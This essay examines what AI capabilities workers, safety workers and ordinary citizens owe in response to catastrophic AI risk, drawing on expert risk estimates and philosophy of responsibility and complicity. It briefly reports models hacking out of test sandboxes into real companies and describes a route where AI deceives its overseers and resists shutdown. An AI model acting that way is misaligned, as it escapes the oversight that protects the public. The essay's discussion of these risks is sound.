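# What AI capabilities workers, AI safety workers and ordinary citizens each owe

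## The three kinds of role and what is at stake

Some people make artificial intelligence more capable for a living. A smaller number try to make it safe, and most people do neither. Many of those who know the technology best think it could end in catastrophe. If they are right, it matters what each group ought to do, and whether someone choosing a career has moral reasons to join one group rather than another. "Differentiated obligations" is the view that people in different roles owe different things in response to the same danger. The rival view is that everyone shares the duty to respond, just as everyone shares the danger.

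### The roles

Capabilities work is research, engineering or support work that makes general AI systems able to do more. Improving the training method behind a chatbot counts, because the same chatbot can also write software or help design its successor, but training a model to read chest X-rays does not. Jacob Coxon had a capabilities job until September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Both are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable models.

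Safety work is technical, policy or advocacy work meant to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, does the technical kind. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) Work counts as safety work because of its aim, so a person can do it for a whole career without making anyone safer. The employer doesn't determine whether work is safety work either, since Hubinger and Coxon worked for the same company.

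An ordinary citizen is anyone who works on neither AI capabilities nor AI safety. One example is a nurse who votes, uses a chatbot to draft letters and has read a few alarming headlines. She contributes to the technology only by paying for her subscription. People in AI safety long saw little need for her help. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces this to an early conviction that a small group of very clever people could save the world without outside help, and that they should work quietly because public attention might set off a race.

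Some jobs don't fit neatly into one kind of role. A security engineer at a frontier company stops thieves from copying its models and builds the sealed environments in which colleagues test them. This looks like valuable safety work. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that models from several developers had hacked their way out of such environments and into real companies, as Nolan reports. But no company could train or sell a frontier model without security, so the same tasks also support capabilities work. Classifying such a job means looking at its particular tasks rather than its title.

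The politician is an ordinary citizen by definition, because she does neither kind of work, but she can help pass a law that stops the work altogether. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to frontier development, has separate advice for politicians. In an older version of its *Take action* page, it tells them to invite or subpoena the heads of AI companies and to set up a committee on the risks. The politician has contributed about as little to the danger as the nurse, who can't subpoena anyone, but she can do far more about it.

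### The stakes as people in the field state them

In September 2026 Hubinger wrote, in support of Coxon's public resignation, that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* notes that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human.

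Other people have been giving numbers like this for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects those of Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher ones, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Surveys depend less on who speaks up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered the relevant question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's answers from May and June 2026, under two assumptions about how fast AI advances by 2030.

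| Who | Outcome | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | within a decade | over 10% |
| Hinton | human extinction | no date | 10–20% |
| Musk | AI catastrophe | no date | up to 20% |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | no date | 25% |
| Irving | human extinction | no date | about 50% |
| Williams | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
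| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | the same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | median 1% / 5% / 10% |

These figures measure different things. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that everybody survives, while the panel counted only deaths. Hubinger's estimate can be roughly compared with the panel's, and it is well above the typical expert's. His decade runs to 2036. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median for that year must fall between its 1% for 2030 and its 5% for 2050, and the panel was judging a milder event than the death of everyone. Very high estimates were unusual among the researchers too. Their median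 and mean differ because most gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who expect disaster are more likely to take a job like Hubinger's. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Nobody can derive any of these numbers from past cases, because there are none. Inside a company, as Axios puts it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

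Still, even the low estimates represent a serious risk. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe as the panel defines it would kill at least 800 million. The panel put the chance of that by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, which works out to at least 16 million expected deaths. Whether the true chance is 2% or 50% greatly affects how much a person should give up because of it, but has little bearing on whether people have obligations at all.

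The route to catastrophe matters as well as the odds, because it affects who is to blame. Axios describes two broad routes. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or an AI system might deceive its overseers and resist being shut down. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has the second in mind. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, in which case most people could die. The people who misuse AI would deserve most of the blame for the first kind of catastrophe, but for the second there may be nobody to blame except those who built the system and those who let them.

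### AI as a normal technology

Many informed people think all this is badly exaggerated. The best-known statement of their case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. A better method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Each stage limits the speed of change. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The limits are stronger still in safety-critical settings. One hospital tool for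 predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests and then missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will have time to adapt and that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. They regard the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. In their view, the remaining dangers are familiar from earlier technologies, inequality among them, and the right response is resilience. They argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, but they decline to put probabilities on any of this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insist that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

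They hold that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, not development. If so, the hospital that buys a bad sepsis tool bears more responsibility than the researcher who improved the underlying method, and the case for special duties on capabilities workers is much weaker.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects nearly all of this, including the slow diffusion, the speed limits and the idea that control without alignment would be enough. The main disagreement is over whether AI can do serious harm before customers adopt it. The adoption figures are more than two years old, but newer ones would not settle this. If a system can do serious harm from inside the company that trained it, slow adoption by hospitals and factories protects nobody. The break-outs that Marks described are some evidence that this can happen, since they occurred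 during testing, though they fell far short of a catastrophe.

A person can doubt superintelligence and still think AI companies are behaving badly. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticises companies for reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence, which he doesn't believe in, and says their attitude has persuaded him to call for intervention. So the sceptical view lowers the stakes but doesn't remove everyone's obligations.

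### The argument for differentiated obligations

An obligation is something a person morally must do, not just something it would be nice to do. A person is responsible for an outcome when it is fair to ask them to answer for it. A person is blameworthy for an act when they deserve criticism for it, which is a separate question from whether the act was wrong. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing but deserves no blame. A negative duty is a duty not to cause or contribute to harm, and a positive duty is a duty to help prevent harm that one did not cause. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens if the person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic replaced Coxon within a month with somebody just as good, his leaving would reduce the company's research by about one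 month of one person's work.

With these in hand, the thesis runs as follows.

1. AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. What a person owes in response depends on that person's contribution to the danger, ability to reduce it, knowledge of it and accepted role.
3. Capabilities workers, safety workers and ordinary citizens differ in these respects.
4. So they owe different things.

Even the low estimates above are consistent with premise 1, though Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the kind of catastrophe most of its defenders have in mind.

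Premise 2 is a claim in moral philosophy. We can test it by asking why somebody who helped to create a danger should owe more than a bystander who could remove it just as easily.

Premise 3 is probably the weakest, though it looks obvious. A researcher may contribute nothing if an equally good replacement is waiting. It is unclear whether a safety worker who joins a frontier company reduces the danger or helps the company. If nobody with power listens to that worker, it is also unclear what their knowledge is worth, or whether speaking out or resigning would change that. Individual citizens have almost no power, but there are many of them, and they elect the people who can issue subpoenas.

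There is fairly good evidence about what people in these roles know. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders, so at least some people in charge of capabilities work know what the worry is. The public is less alarmed than the experts, at least about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely it was that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%.

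The step to the conclusion also needs care, because premise 3 is about groups and obligations fall on individuals. A junior engineer who maintains a payroll system at OpenAI may contribute less to the danger, and have less power over it, than a senator. If obligations depend on contribution and ability, then "capabilities worker" is only a rough guide to what someone owes.

### Advice by audience

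People who write about AI risk for general readers often assume something like the thesis. Two examples show how it works in practice, though neither author is an authority on ethics or argues for the thesis at length.

In "AI xrisk", an undated online essay written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, Alek Westover thinks catastrophe by the end of 2028 is very likely, with odds that vary between 80% and 90% across the essay. He then gives advice by occupation. Professors and other respected figures should probably keep their jobs and use their standing to reach decision makers. Software engineers, especially those close to machine learning, should move into technical safety research, but shouldn't quit before they have an offer. He badly wants policy people. Everyone else should consider putting their present work on hold. He tells all of them not to contribute in any way to more capable general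 AI, though he accepts more capable AI for healthcare. He lists doing nothing among the things that would be really bad.

In his web-book *Better without AI*, David Chapman worries mainly about a different danger, disasters short of extinction in which AI wrecks people's ability to make sense of the world and act in it. Fluidity Audiobooks' *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), a recording of two of its chapters, lists the audiences he addresses: the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments. He regards databases of personal information from internet surveillance as a main resource for harmful AI, and the notes to the recording link to guides on online privacy and to ad-blocking software. Another recording, *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), contains his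 proposal to give AI a bad name, which rests on his theory that the advertising industry pays for much AI research to improve its own image. The nurse could act on these suggestions this evening, whereas Westover offers her much less unless she is willing to change her life.

Advice written for different audiences can also conflict. Westover advises software engineers to go into technical safety research. On its current page, PauseAI tells most newcomers to alignment to consider switching to advocacy, arguing that without a pause they won't have time to build a useful career. They disagree about what works, and two people could disagree about that while agreeing entirely about what anyone owes.

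Westover's list is also compatible with the rival view that everybody has the same two duties, to refrain from adding to the danger and to help as far as they can, and that a person's job affects only what it takes to fulfil them. His ban on capabilities work is a negative duty that applies to the nurse as much as to Coxon, though the nurse never has occasion to break it. His positive advice varies with what each reader can do.

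## Why one person may owe more than another

One person may owe more than another because they contribute more to the danger, can do more to reduce it, know more about it or have accepted a role that carries responsibility for it. Philosophers often add that a person may owe more if they benefit from whatever causes the danger.

To compare the grounds for owing more, suppose a swimmer is drowning beside a pier while three people watch: the man who pushed him in, the lifeguard on duty and a passer-by. If any of them could save him by throwing a lifebelt, all three have a duty to make sure that somebody does, and it hardly matters who. Now suppose there is no lifebelt, and whoever jumps in will break an arm on the rocks. If all three swim equally well, the passer-by should surely go last, and may even be entitled to refuse. The man who pushed him can't refuse, because somebody else would then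 suffer for what he did. The lifeguard can't refuse either, having taken a job that sometimes involves getting hurt. So a person who owes more should act before others do, and must accept burdens that others may refuse.

### What "responsible" means

We might call both the pusher and the lifeguard responsible for the swimmer, but in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, which opens the discussion in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board because that was his job (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it (causal responsibility). A rumour that he was insane raised the question of whether he was responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). If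 he was sane, a court could hold him responsible and punish him (liability-responsibility).

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list. They assume that people have the capacity to be responsible, and distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. It is fair to ask a person to explain an outcome if they helped to cause it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is fair to blame them only if they also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care people can expect from one another.

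Their test counts a person's conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. If the swimmer drowns, that set includes the push, the deep water, his inability to save himself and the fact that nobody pulled him out. The passer-by who did nothing is therefore a cause of his death, just as the pusher is. So causation in this broad sense can't explain why the pusher owes more. The pusher differs from the others because he started the danger, while they only failed to end it.

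People easily confuse causing harm with being to blame for it. NHS England advises staff who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because it sounds like an accusation. But someone who trips over a rope and knocks another person into the water has caused the danger without deserving blame, even if most of us would still expect him to go in first to help. A lifeguard who swims out at once but arrives too late doesn't deserve blame either, although the rescue was his job.

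### Who should put things right

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who should act to put a bad situation right. "Remedial responsibility" is his term for a special obligation to do so. In a passage that Thom Brooks quotes, Miller argues that it is morally intolerable to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, so we have to hold some person or group responsible for relieving it.

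To decide who should help a victim, Miller looks at how people are connected to the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* summarises the version of his theory in his 2007 book, which lists six kinds of connection. A person may be to blame for the victim's condition, may have brought it about by a choice without being to blame, or may simply have been one of its causes. A person may also have benefited from it, be able to help, or belong to the same community. Any one of these can be enough. When they point to different people, Miller has no fixed ranking and weighs the connections case by case. At the pier, the pusher is to blame and everybody present can help, but none of the six connections quite fits the lifeguard.

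Ability is harder to apply than it looks because, as Miller points out, it mixes up how well a person would do the job and how much they would sacrifice by doing it. The strongest swimmer on the beach may also be the most frightened, and if she is only slightly stronger than the next person, it isn't obvious that she should be the one to go. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophy blog post that quotes this passage, argues for leaving sacrifice out. Of two equally good rescuers, one is wearing a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that the sea will ruin, and the blogger thinks their obligations are equally strong. That seems right, but only because clothes matter so little compared with a life. If one of them risked a broken arm instead, that would affect who should go. It is clearer to treat who can help and how much they would sacrifice as separate questions.

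Brooks raises a more serious objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. On Miller's theory, states that are to blame for suffering they caused abroad may escape the duty to remedy it. The same could happen at the pier. If the passer-by is a champion swimmer and the pusher is a poor one, ability may outweigh everything else, leaving the pusher with no duty. But the duties can be divided. The champion should rescue the victim, and the pusher should pay her medical bills. Similarly, a company that has made AI more dangerous might owe money for safety research that outsiders would do better.

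The parallel debate about climate change is mainly about who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three rival principles, which place the cost on those who polluted, those who benefited or those best able to pay. Critics of charging polluters object that few people knew before about 1990 that greenhouse gases could change the climate. Defenders answer that a country can be liable for harm it caused even if it was not morally at fault. Critics of charging beneficiaries object that people often can't help benefiting. Suppose the pusher wanted the swimmer's place in a queue for ice cream, and the passer-by moved up one place as a result. She gained from the push, but nobody would say she must go into the water because of it. Benefit seems to matter more when a person sought it and could give it up, as an AI researcher can give up company shares.

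### Responsibility without blame

Miller starts with somebody already in trouble, but an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, and if one happens, thousands of people will have contributed to it. Iris Marion Young's theory suits this better, though she wrote about the clothing industry. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) asks what shoppers owe to sweatshop workers on the other side of the world, some of them 13 or 14 years old, who sew for up to 16 hours a day. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so nobody could trace one shopper's effect on one worker. The factory owners also had an excuse, which was that a rival would undercut them if they treated workers better.

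Young keeps what she calls the liability model, the ordinary practice of finding and blaming the people at fault. It fits managers who hire thugs to beat their workers. She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they deserve blame. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott changes nothing. An AI company that says it can't slow down because its rivals won't is making the same excuse as a factory owner who blames competition for bad working conditions. Young's theory suggests that the company should help change the rules for itself and its rivals.

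People who share a responsibility may owe different amounts. In Young's later work, four things affect what a person should do. The first is power over the process. The second is privilege, meaning the ability to absorb the cost of change, which a middle-class shopper has but a shopper on the minimum wage doesn't. The third is interest, or having a stake in the outcome. The fourth is collective ability, which people have if they already belong to a union, a church or another body that can coordinate its members.

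Surprisingly, having an interest in fixing a problem gives responsibilities to its victims. Sweatshop workers may have a duty to speak out about their conditions, unless doing so would be too great a burden. On this view, a nurse has some responsibility for AI safety just because an AI disaster could kill her.

It is much less clear what counts as a connection. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) tries to answer this question. The nurse pays for a chatbot. Her brother has never used one, but his pension fund owns shares in a chipmaker, and his old forum posts may be in the training data. If all of this counts, almost everyone is connected to AI, and a theory based on connection would distinguish people mainly by their power.

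### Accepting a role

The lifeguard's duty comes with the job. Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) is an influential account of such duties, and Simmons (2000) summarizes and disputes its main claims in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*. Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. On his account, what the obligation requires depends on the role's purpose, and its force comes from the role itself. His examples of roles include bus driver, sister and citizen.

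On the usual view, people acquire role obligations by signing up for the role. Hardimon thinks this distorts morality, since nobody signs up to be a sister. He holds that an unchosen role can bind a person as long as they would accept it on reflection. Simmons defends a version of the usual view, on which an institution can't create a moral duty merely by assigning it.

The dispute matters for the nurse, who never agreed to be a citizen. If Hardimon is right, she may have a duty as a citizen to pay some attention to what her government does about AI. If Simmons is right, any such duty needs another basis, such as her interest in the outcome. AI researchers signed contracts, so both philosophers could agree that the researchers have role obligations.

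A capabilities job exists to make AI more capable, so going by the role alone, the researcher who owes the public most would be the one who trains the best models. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) compares several ways a role might affect what its holder should do. The role's duties might be weighed alongside all the person's other reasons, or the role might bring its own moral code that excludes those reasons. Russell prefers a third model, in which a role filters the reasons that apply to its holder.

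Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that a professional role does not exempt anyone from ordinary morality. *The moral responsibilities of scientists* (Douglas, 2003) distinguishes the responsibilities of being a scientist, such as upholding the ethical standards of research, from the general responsibilities that everybody has. These general responsibilities include duties not to be reckless (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people) or negligent (overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed). A researcher can follow every rule of the laboratory and still be reckless or negligent. *The moral terrain of science* (Douglas, 2014) also distinguishes minimum demands from ideals. Warning colleagues about a danger might be a minimum demand on a scientist, while giving up a career to fight it might be an ideal.

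Scientists can pass some of this burden to others, but not all of it. In *Shadows of science and responsibility* (2011), Douglas argues that the more oversight scientists accept, the less responsibility they bear, but they lose some freedom to choose their work. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2017), she argued in a lecture there that experts can share the job of thinking through the risks of their work but can never get rid of it entirely.

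An AI company might prefer to divide the burden between two teams, one making models more capable and the other making them safe. Politi (2024) offers some support for this in *The collective responsibilities of science*, arguing that a research group can reconcile responsibilities that leave an individual scientist unsure what to do. But the division works only if the company listens to both teams. If the safety team can't get anything changed, the capabilities team can't leave the problem to it.

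Knowledge gives researchers a further duty, which is to tell others what they know. Even a child at the pier who can't swim, and who had nothing to do with the push, can still shout. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (Dent, 2018) describes how two researchers filed 42 requests in 23 American states for information about the predictive software that governments were using. Only one jurisdiction could tell them what the algorithms were and how they were developed. Dent concludes that when buyers can't judge a system, the people who understand it have to be honest and forthcoming about it. The gap in understanding between the people who train frontier models and the nurse is at least as wide.

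### The grounds applied to AI

| Ground | Capabilities worker | Safety worker | Ordinary citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the danger | direct, but shared with many others | usually small; more if the work helps a company build or sell models | slight: a subscription, some data |
| Ability, acting alone | can stop, or object from inside | can look for dangers and fixes | very little, unless in office |
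| Ability, acting with others | large, if a whole team refuses | moderate | large, through elections |
| Knowledge | high, especially about what models can do | high, especially about how they fail | mostly second-hand |
| Benefit | salary, often shares | salary, sometimes shares | useful products |
| Accepted role | to make AI more capable | to make AI safer | citizenship, if unchosen roles count |
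| Interest in avoiding catastrophe | same as everyone's | same as everyone's | same as everyone's |

The grounds disagree most sharply about who comes first. By contribution it is the capabilities worker, who resembles the pusher. By accepted role it is the safety worker, who resembles the lifeguard. But with AI the swimmer is still on the pier, and the easiest way to save him is for the people pushing him to stop. Only capabilities workers can do that, so in their case contribution and ability support the same conclusion, at least if enough of them stop together. (Whether a small contribution makes a person complicit, meaning morally responsible for a wrong whose main author is someone else, is a further question.)

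A person who takes a job in order to help can owe more than someone who never cared, because other people rely on the job being done. Swimmers go further out when they see a lifeguard, and parents watch their children less closely. If politicians worry less about AI because companies have safety teams, a safety worker who knows that her team can't do its job owes them a warning that an ordinary citizen doesn't owe.

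But the role has to be fair. Porter and colleagues point out that a role-responsibility should be achievable with the support available and shouldn't conflict with the person's other duties. They also describe the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures, and only the driver bore criminal liability. Similarly, an AI safety worker could easily be blamed for decisions made by people with far more power.

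As a group, citizens can do as much as anybody, but they know the least. A person can't act on a danger they have never heard of, so a nurse, for example, can do little until somebody better informed tells her about it. People who work in AI are therefore partly responsible for what citizens do.

### The consequentialist objection

An impartial consequentialist would reject most of the table. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and impartial ones count everybody's good equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that if my friend's well-being matters no more than a stranger's, our friendship alone gives me no obligation to her. The same goes for a colleague or a fellow citizen. On this view, everyone has a single duty, to do the most good, and only their opportunities differ. Young names Peter Singer and Peter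 Unger as prominent philosophers who hold that our obligations to all people are identical.

Critics associate this outlook with "negative responsibility", a doctrine discussed in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015). It holds that a person is as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they do, which removes the difference between negative and positive duties. If the pusher and the passer-by swim equally well, and a broken arm would be equally bad for each, a consequentialist has no reason to care which of them jumps.

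Much of the practical advice would stay the same, because people have different opportunities. A capabilities researcher, unlike the nurse, can refuse to train a model. The disagreement appears when a person could do more good by causing harm. Suppose somebody offers the passer-by enough money to save two lives if she pushes one man in and lets him drown. A consequentialist who counts only those effects has to tell her to push.

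Most people think she mustn't, and deontologists can explain why. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) distinguish duties that come with a relationship, such as a parent's, from constraints against torturing or unjustly killing anyone. Constraints can forbid an act even when it would do more good. They protect strangers as well as friends, so the reply to the consequentialist doesn't depend on a special tie between AI researchers and the public.

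For a researcher, the equivalent is taking a capabilities job and giving the salary away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of the work adds one expected death and the donations save ten people. A consequentialist would count a net gain of nine lives. A strict constraint against causing harm would still forbid the job. A moderate one might treat causing a death as several times worse than failing to prevent one, in which case the ten lives saved would outweigh the death if the multiple were five but not if it were twenty. Deontologists don't agree on the multiple, so the reply shows that harm and help don't trade one for one but doesn't settle the rate.

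A second difficulty is that the familiar constraints concern harms that are certain, such as killing, whereas capabilities research adds a little to a risk. Driving also adds to risk, and we don't forbid it. So the constraint has to cover unreasonable risks, as Douglas's duty not to be reckless does, and somebody has to decide which risks those are.

The reply also doesn't give capabilities workers a basic duty that nobody else has, because the ban on pushing, like Westover's ban on capabilities work, applies to everyone. Under that ban, those who have already pushed owe a rescue or compensation. Deontologists can therefore accept that everyone starts with the same duties, as long as doing the most good isn't the only one.

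Consequentialists also have an answer to the pier case. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) examines how far an impartial utilitarian can accommodate special obligations like a parent's. One way is to treat them as useful arrangements. A beach with a lifeguard is safer than one where 200 people each assume that someone else is watching, and making pushers bear the burden of rescue discourages pushing. That would justify expecting more of safety workers and of capabilities workers. But it makes the pusher's duty depend on its effects on future behaviour, which seems wrong. He should still be the one to break his arm even if nobody else would ever hear about it and he would never push anyone again.

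### Differences within groups

Even if people can owe different amounts, the three roles may be a poor way of sorting them, as the examples of the payroll engineer and the senator suggest. A canteen cook at a frontier AI company arguably supports capabilities research, since researchers get more done when they are well fed. But another cook would contribute almost as much, and she knows only what she has overheard about AI and agreed only to cook. The senator has far more power, can ask for expert briefings and has accepted a public role that involves protecting people. On every important ground the senator owes more, even though grouping the cook with capabilities workers and the senator with ordinary citizens suggests the opposite.

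A person's role is only evidence of their contribution, ability and knowledge. General advice has to rely on such evidence because its writer doesn't know each reader's circumstances. Someone deciding what they themselves owe should look directly at their own work, options and knowledge, which makes guessing from their role unnecessary. They can then ask how much they have to sacrifice, and whether that depends on other people doing their fair share.

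The role itself still matters in some ways. The safety worker and the senator made commitments that other people rely on, and those commitments bind them whatever the average member of their group is like. A person who trains frontier models also has more reason than most to find out what could go wrong, so ignorance is a worse excuse for them than for the nurse. A role can also give someone a share in power that belongs to a group. If the staff of an AI company threaten to walk out unless it delays a dangerous model, the cook can join them but the senator can't.

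## Contribution to harm, knowledge and blame in capabilities work

If capabilities workers resemble the man who pushes the swimmer off the pier, they are breaching a negative duty. But a researcher who improves a training method hurts nobody at the time. If people eventually die, many colleagues, customers and rivals will have acted between the research and the deaths. So it isn't obvious that the researcher does any harm, or deserves blame for it.

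### Doing harm and allowing harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* shows that much depends on whether consequentialists are right that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. If they are, a doctor who may let a patient die may also give a lethal injection, and an air force may bomb civilians whenever that would reduce the total number of deaths.

Philosophers also disagree about where the line between doing and allowing harm falls. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard 2024) reviews the main proposals. For Philippa Foot, a person does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to the harm, and allows harm by failing to stop a sequence already under way. Warren Quinn asked whether the person contributed through an action or an inaction. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed counterfactual tests, which compare what happened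 with what would have happened if the person had been absent or had behaved differently.

Consider a pretraining lead, who runs the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. If that model later escapes and kills people, the lead did harm on Foot's account, because the training run started the sequence, and on Quinn's, because launching it was an action. A nurse who never wrote to her senator about AI only allowed it. The counterfactual tests are kinder to the lead if a rival would have trained an equally dangerous model anyway. But a hired killer doesn't merely allow a death because a second killer was waiting round the corner. (Whether it matters in some other way that someone else would do the work is a separate question.)

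A ban on doing harm can easily become too strict. Driving to the shops delays other drivers, which changes who meets whom, and decades later someone may die as a result. Woollard suggests a limit in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*. People can't consider every harmful consequence of what they do, so they have to respond only to those with some feature that makes them easy to notice. Nobody can foresee a death caused by driving to the shops, but a researcher at Anthropic can hardly miss the danger of AI, since the company's chief executive talks about it in public.

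### Imposing a risk without consent

The researcher does not know that anybody will die, so the relevant duty is to avoid imposing certain risks. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

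If the driver jumps without asking and lands safely, he has still wronged his passengers, because the risk was theirs to accept or refuse. If AI companies are doing something similar, they wrong people when they impose the risk, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Capabilities workers may then already be contributing to that wrong.

Driving also imposes risks on strangers, but most people accept it because each trip adds only a tiny risk, drivers impose that risk on one another, nearly everybody benefits from roads, and speed limits and insurance exist. Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Its risk is far larger than that of any car trip, even by the Forecasting Research Institute panel's low estimates. The nurse imposes no comparable risk on the pretraining lead, and insurance could not compensate the people who died.

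In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring permission from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, and asks instead for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. But a majority can't consent on behalf of everybody else. If two of the three passengers vote to jump, the third has still not agreed. A majority can provide democratic authority, which people accept for some dangerous decisions, such as building a nuclear power station. So Häggström's demand is more plausible as a claim about who should decide than as a claim about consent. No researcher can organise a world referendum, but they can find out whether their employer supports or fights laws that would give the public a say.

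### Kutz on shared projects

An employee's share of the risk can amount to thousands of expected deaths, even if the employee thinks it is too small to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction and that 5,000 employees contribute equally. Each adds only 0.0002 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, the company's contribution amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and each employee's share is 16,400.

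The calculation assumes that each person makes a difference, which may be false. Christopher Kutz's account of complicity doesn't need that assumption. His Complicity Principle (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018) holds that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference they make themselves. Kutz explains this through "participatory intentions". If I buy wine for our picnic and you buy cheese, each of us is doing our part in having a picnic, and each can say "we had a picnic". Likewise, each member of a group that does wrong can say "we did it".

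Kutz anticipates the employee who says they only do their own job. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the mines but is still complicit through constant dealings with the company. Kutz also imagines Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory on Defense Department-funded research into technology that will probably go into weapons. Miriam says "I only work in the lab", but Kutz replies that her work makes no sense apart from the larger project it serves.

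Pauer-Studer objects that this reply relies too much on psychology. Some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between their job and its purpose, and they shouldn't escape complicity for that reason. She proposes asking whether a person can coherently describe their job as harmless, given the aims and rules of the organisation that defines the job. Unlike an engineer at a payroll company, an engineer at a frontier company who says "I just make useful software" has to reconcile this with working for a firm that is trying to build superintelligence and uses the income from that software to do it.

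Kutz's principle separates staff from customers fairly well. The nurse buys a chatbot subscription without joining the company's project. But the principle doesn't distinguish among the staff, because it applies to the canteen cook as much as to the pretraining lead. It would also make some safety workers accountable, though they might deny that they share the project. To say who is more to blame, we need an account that allows for degrees of blame.

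### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

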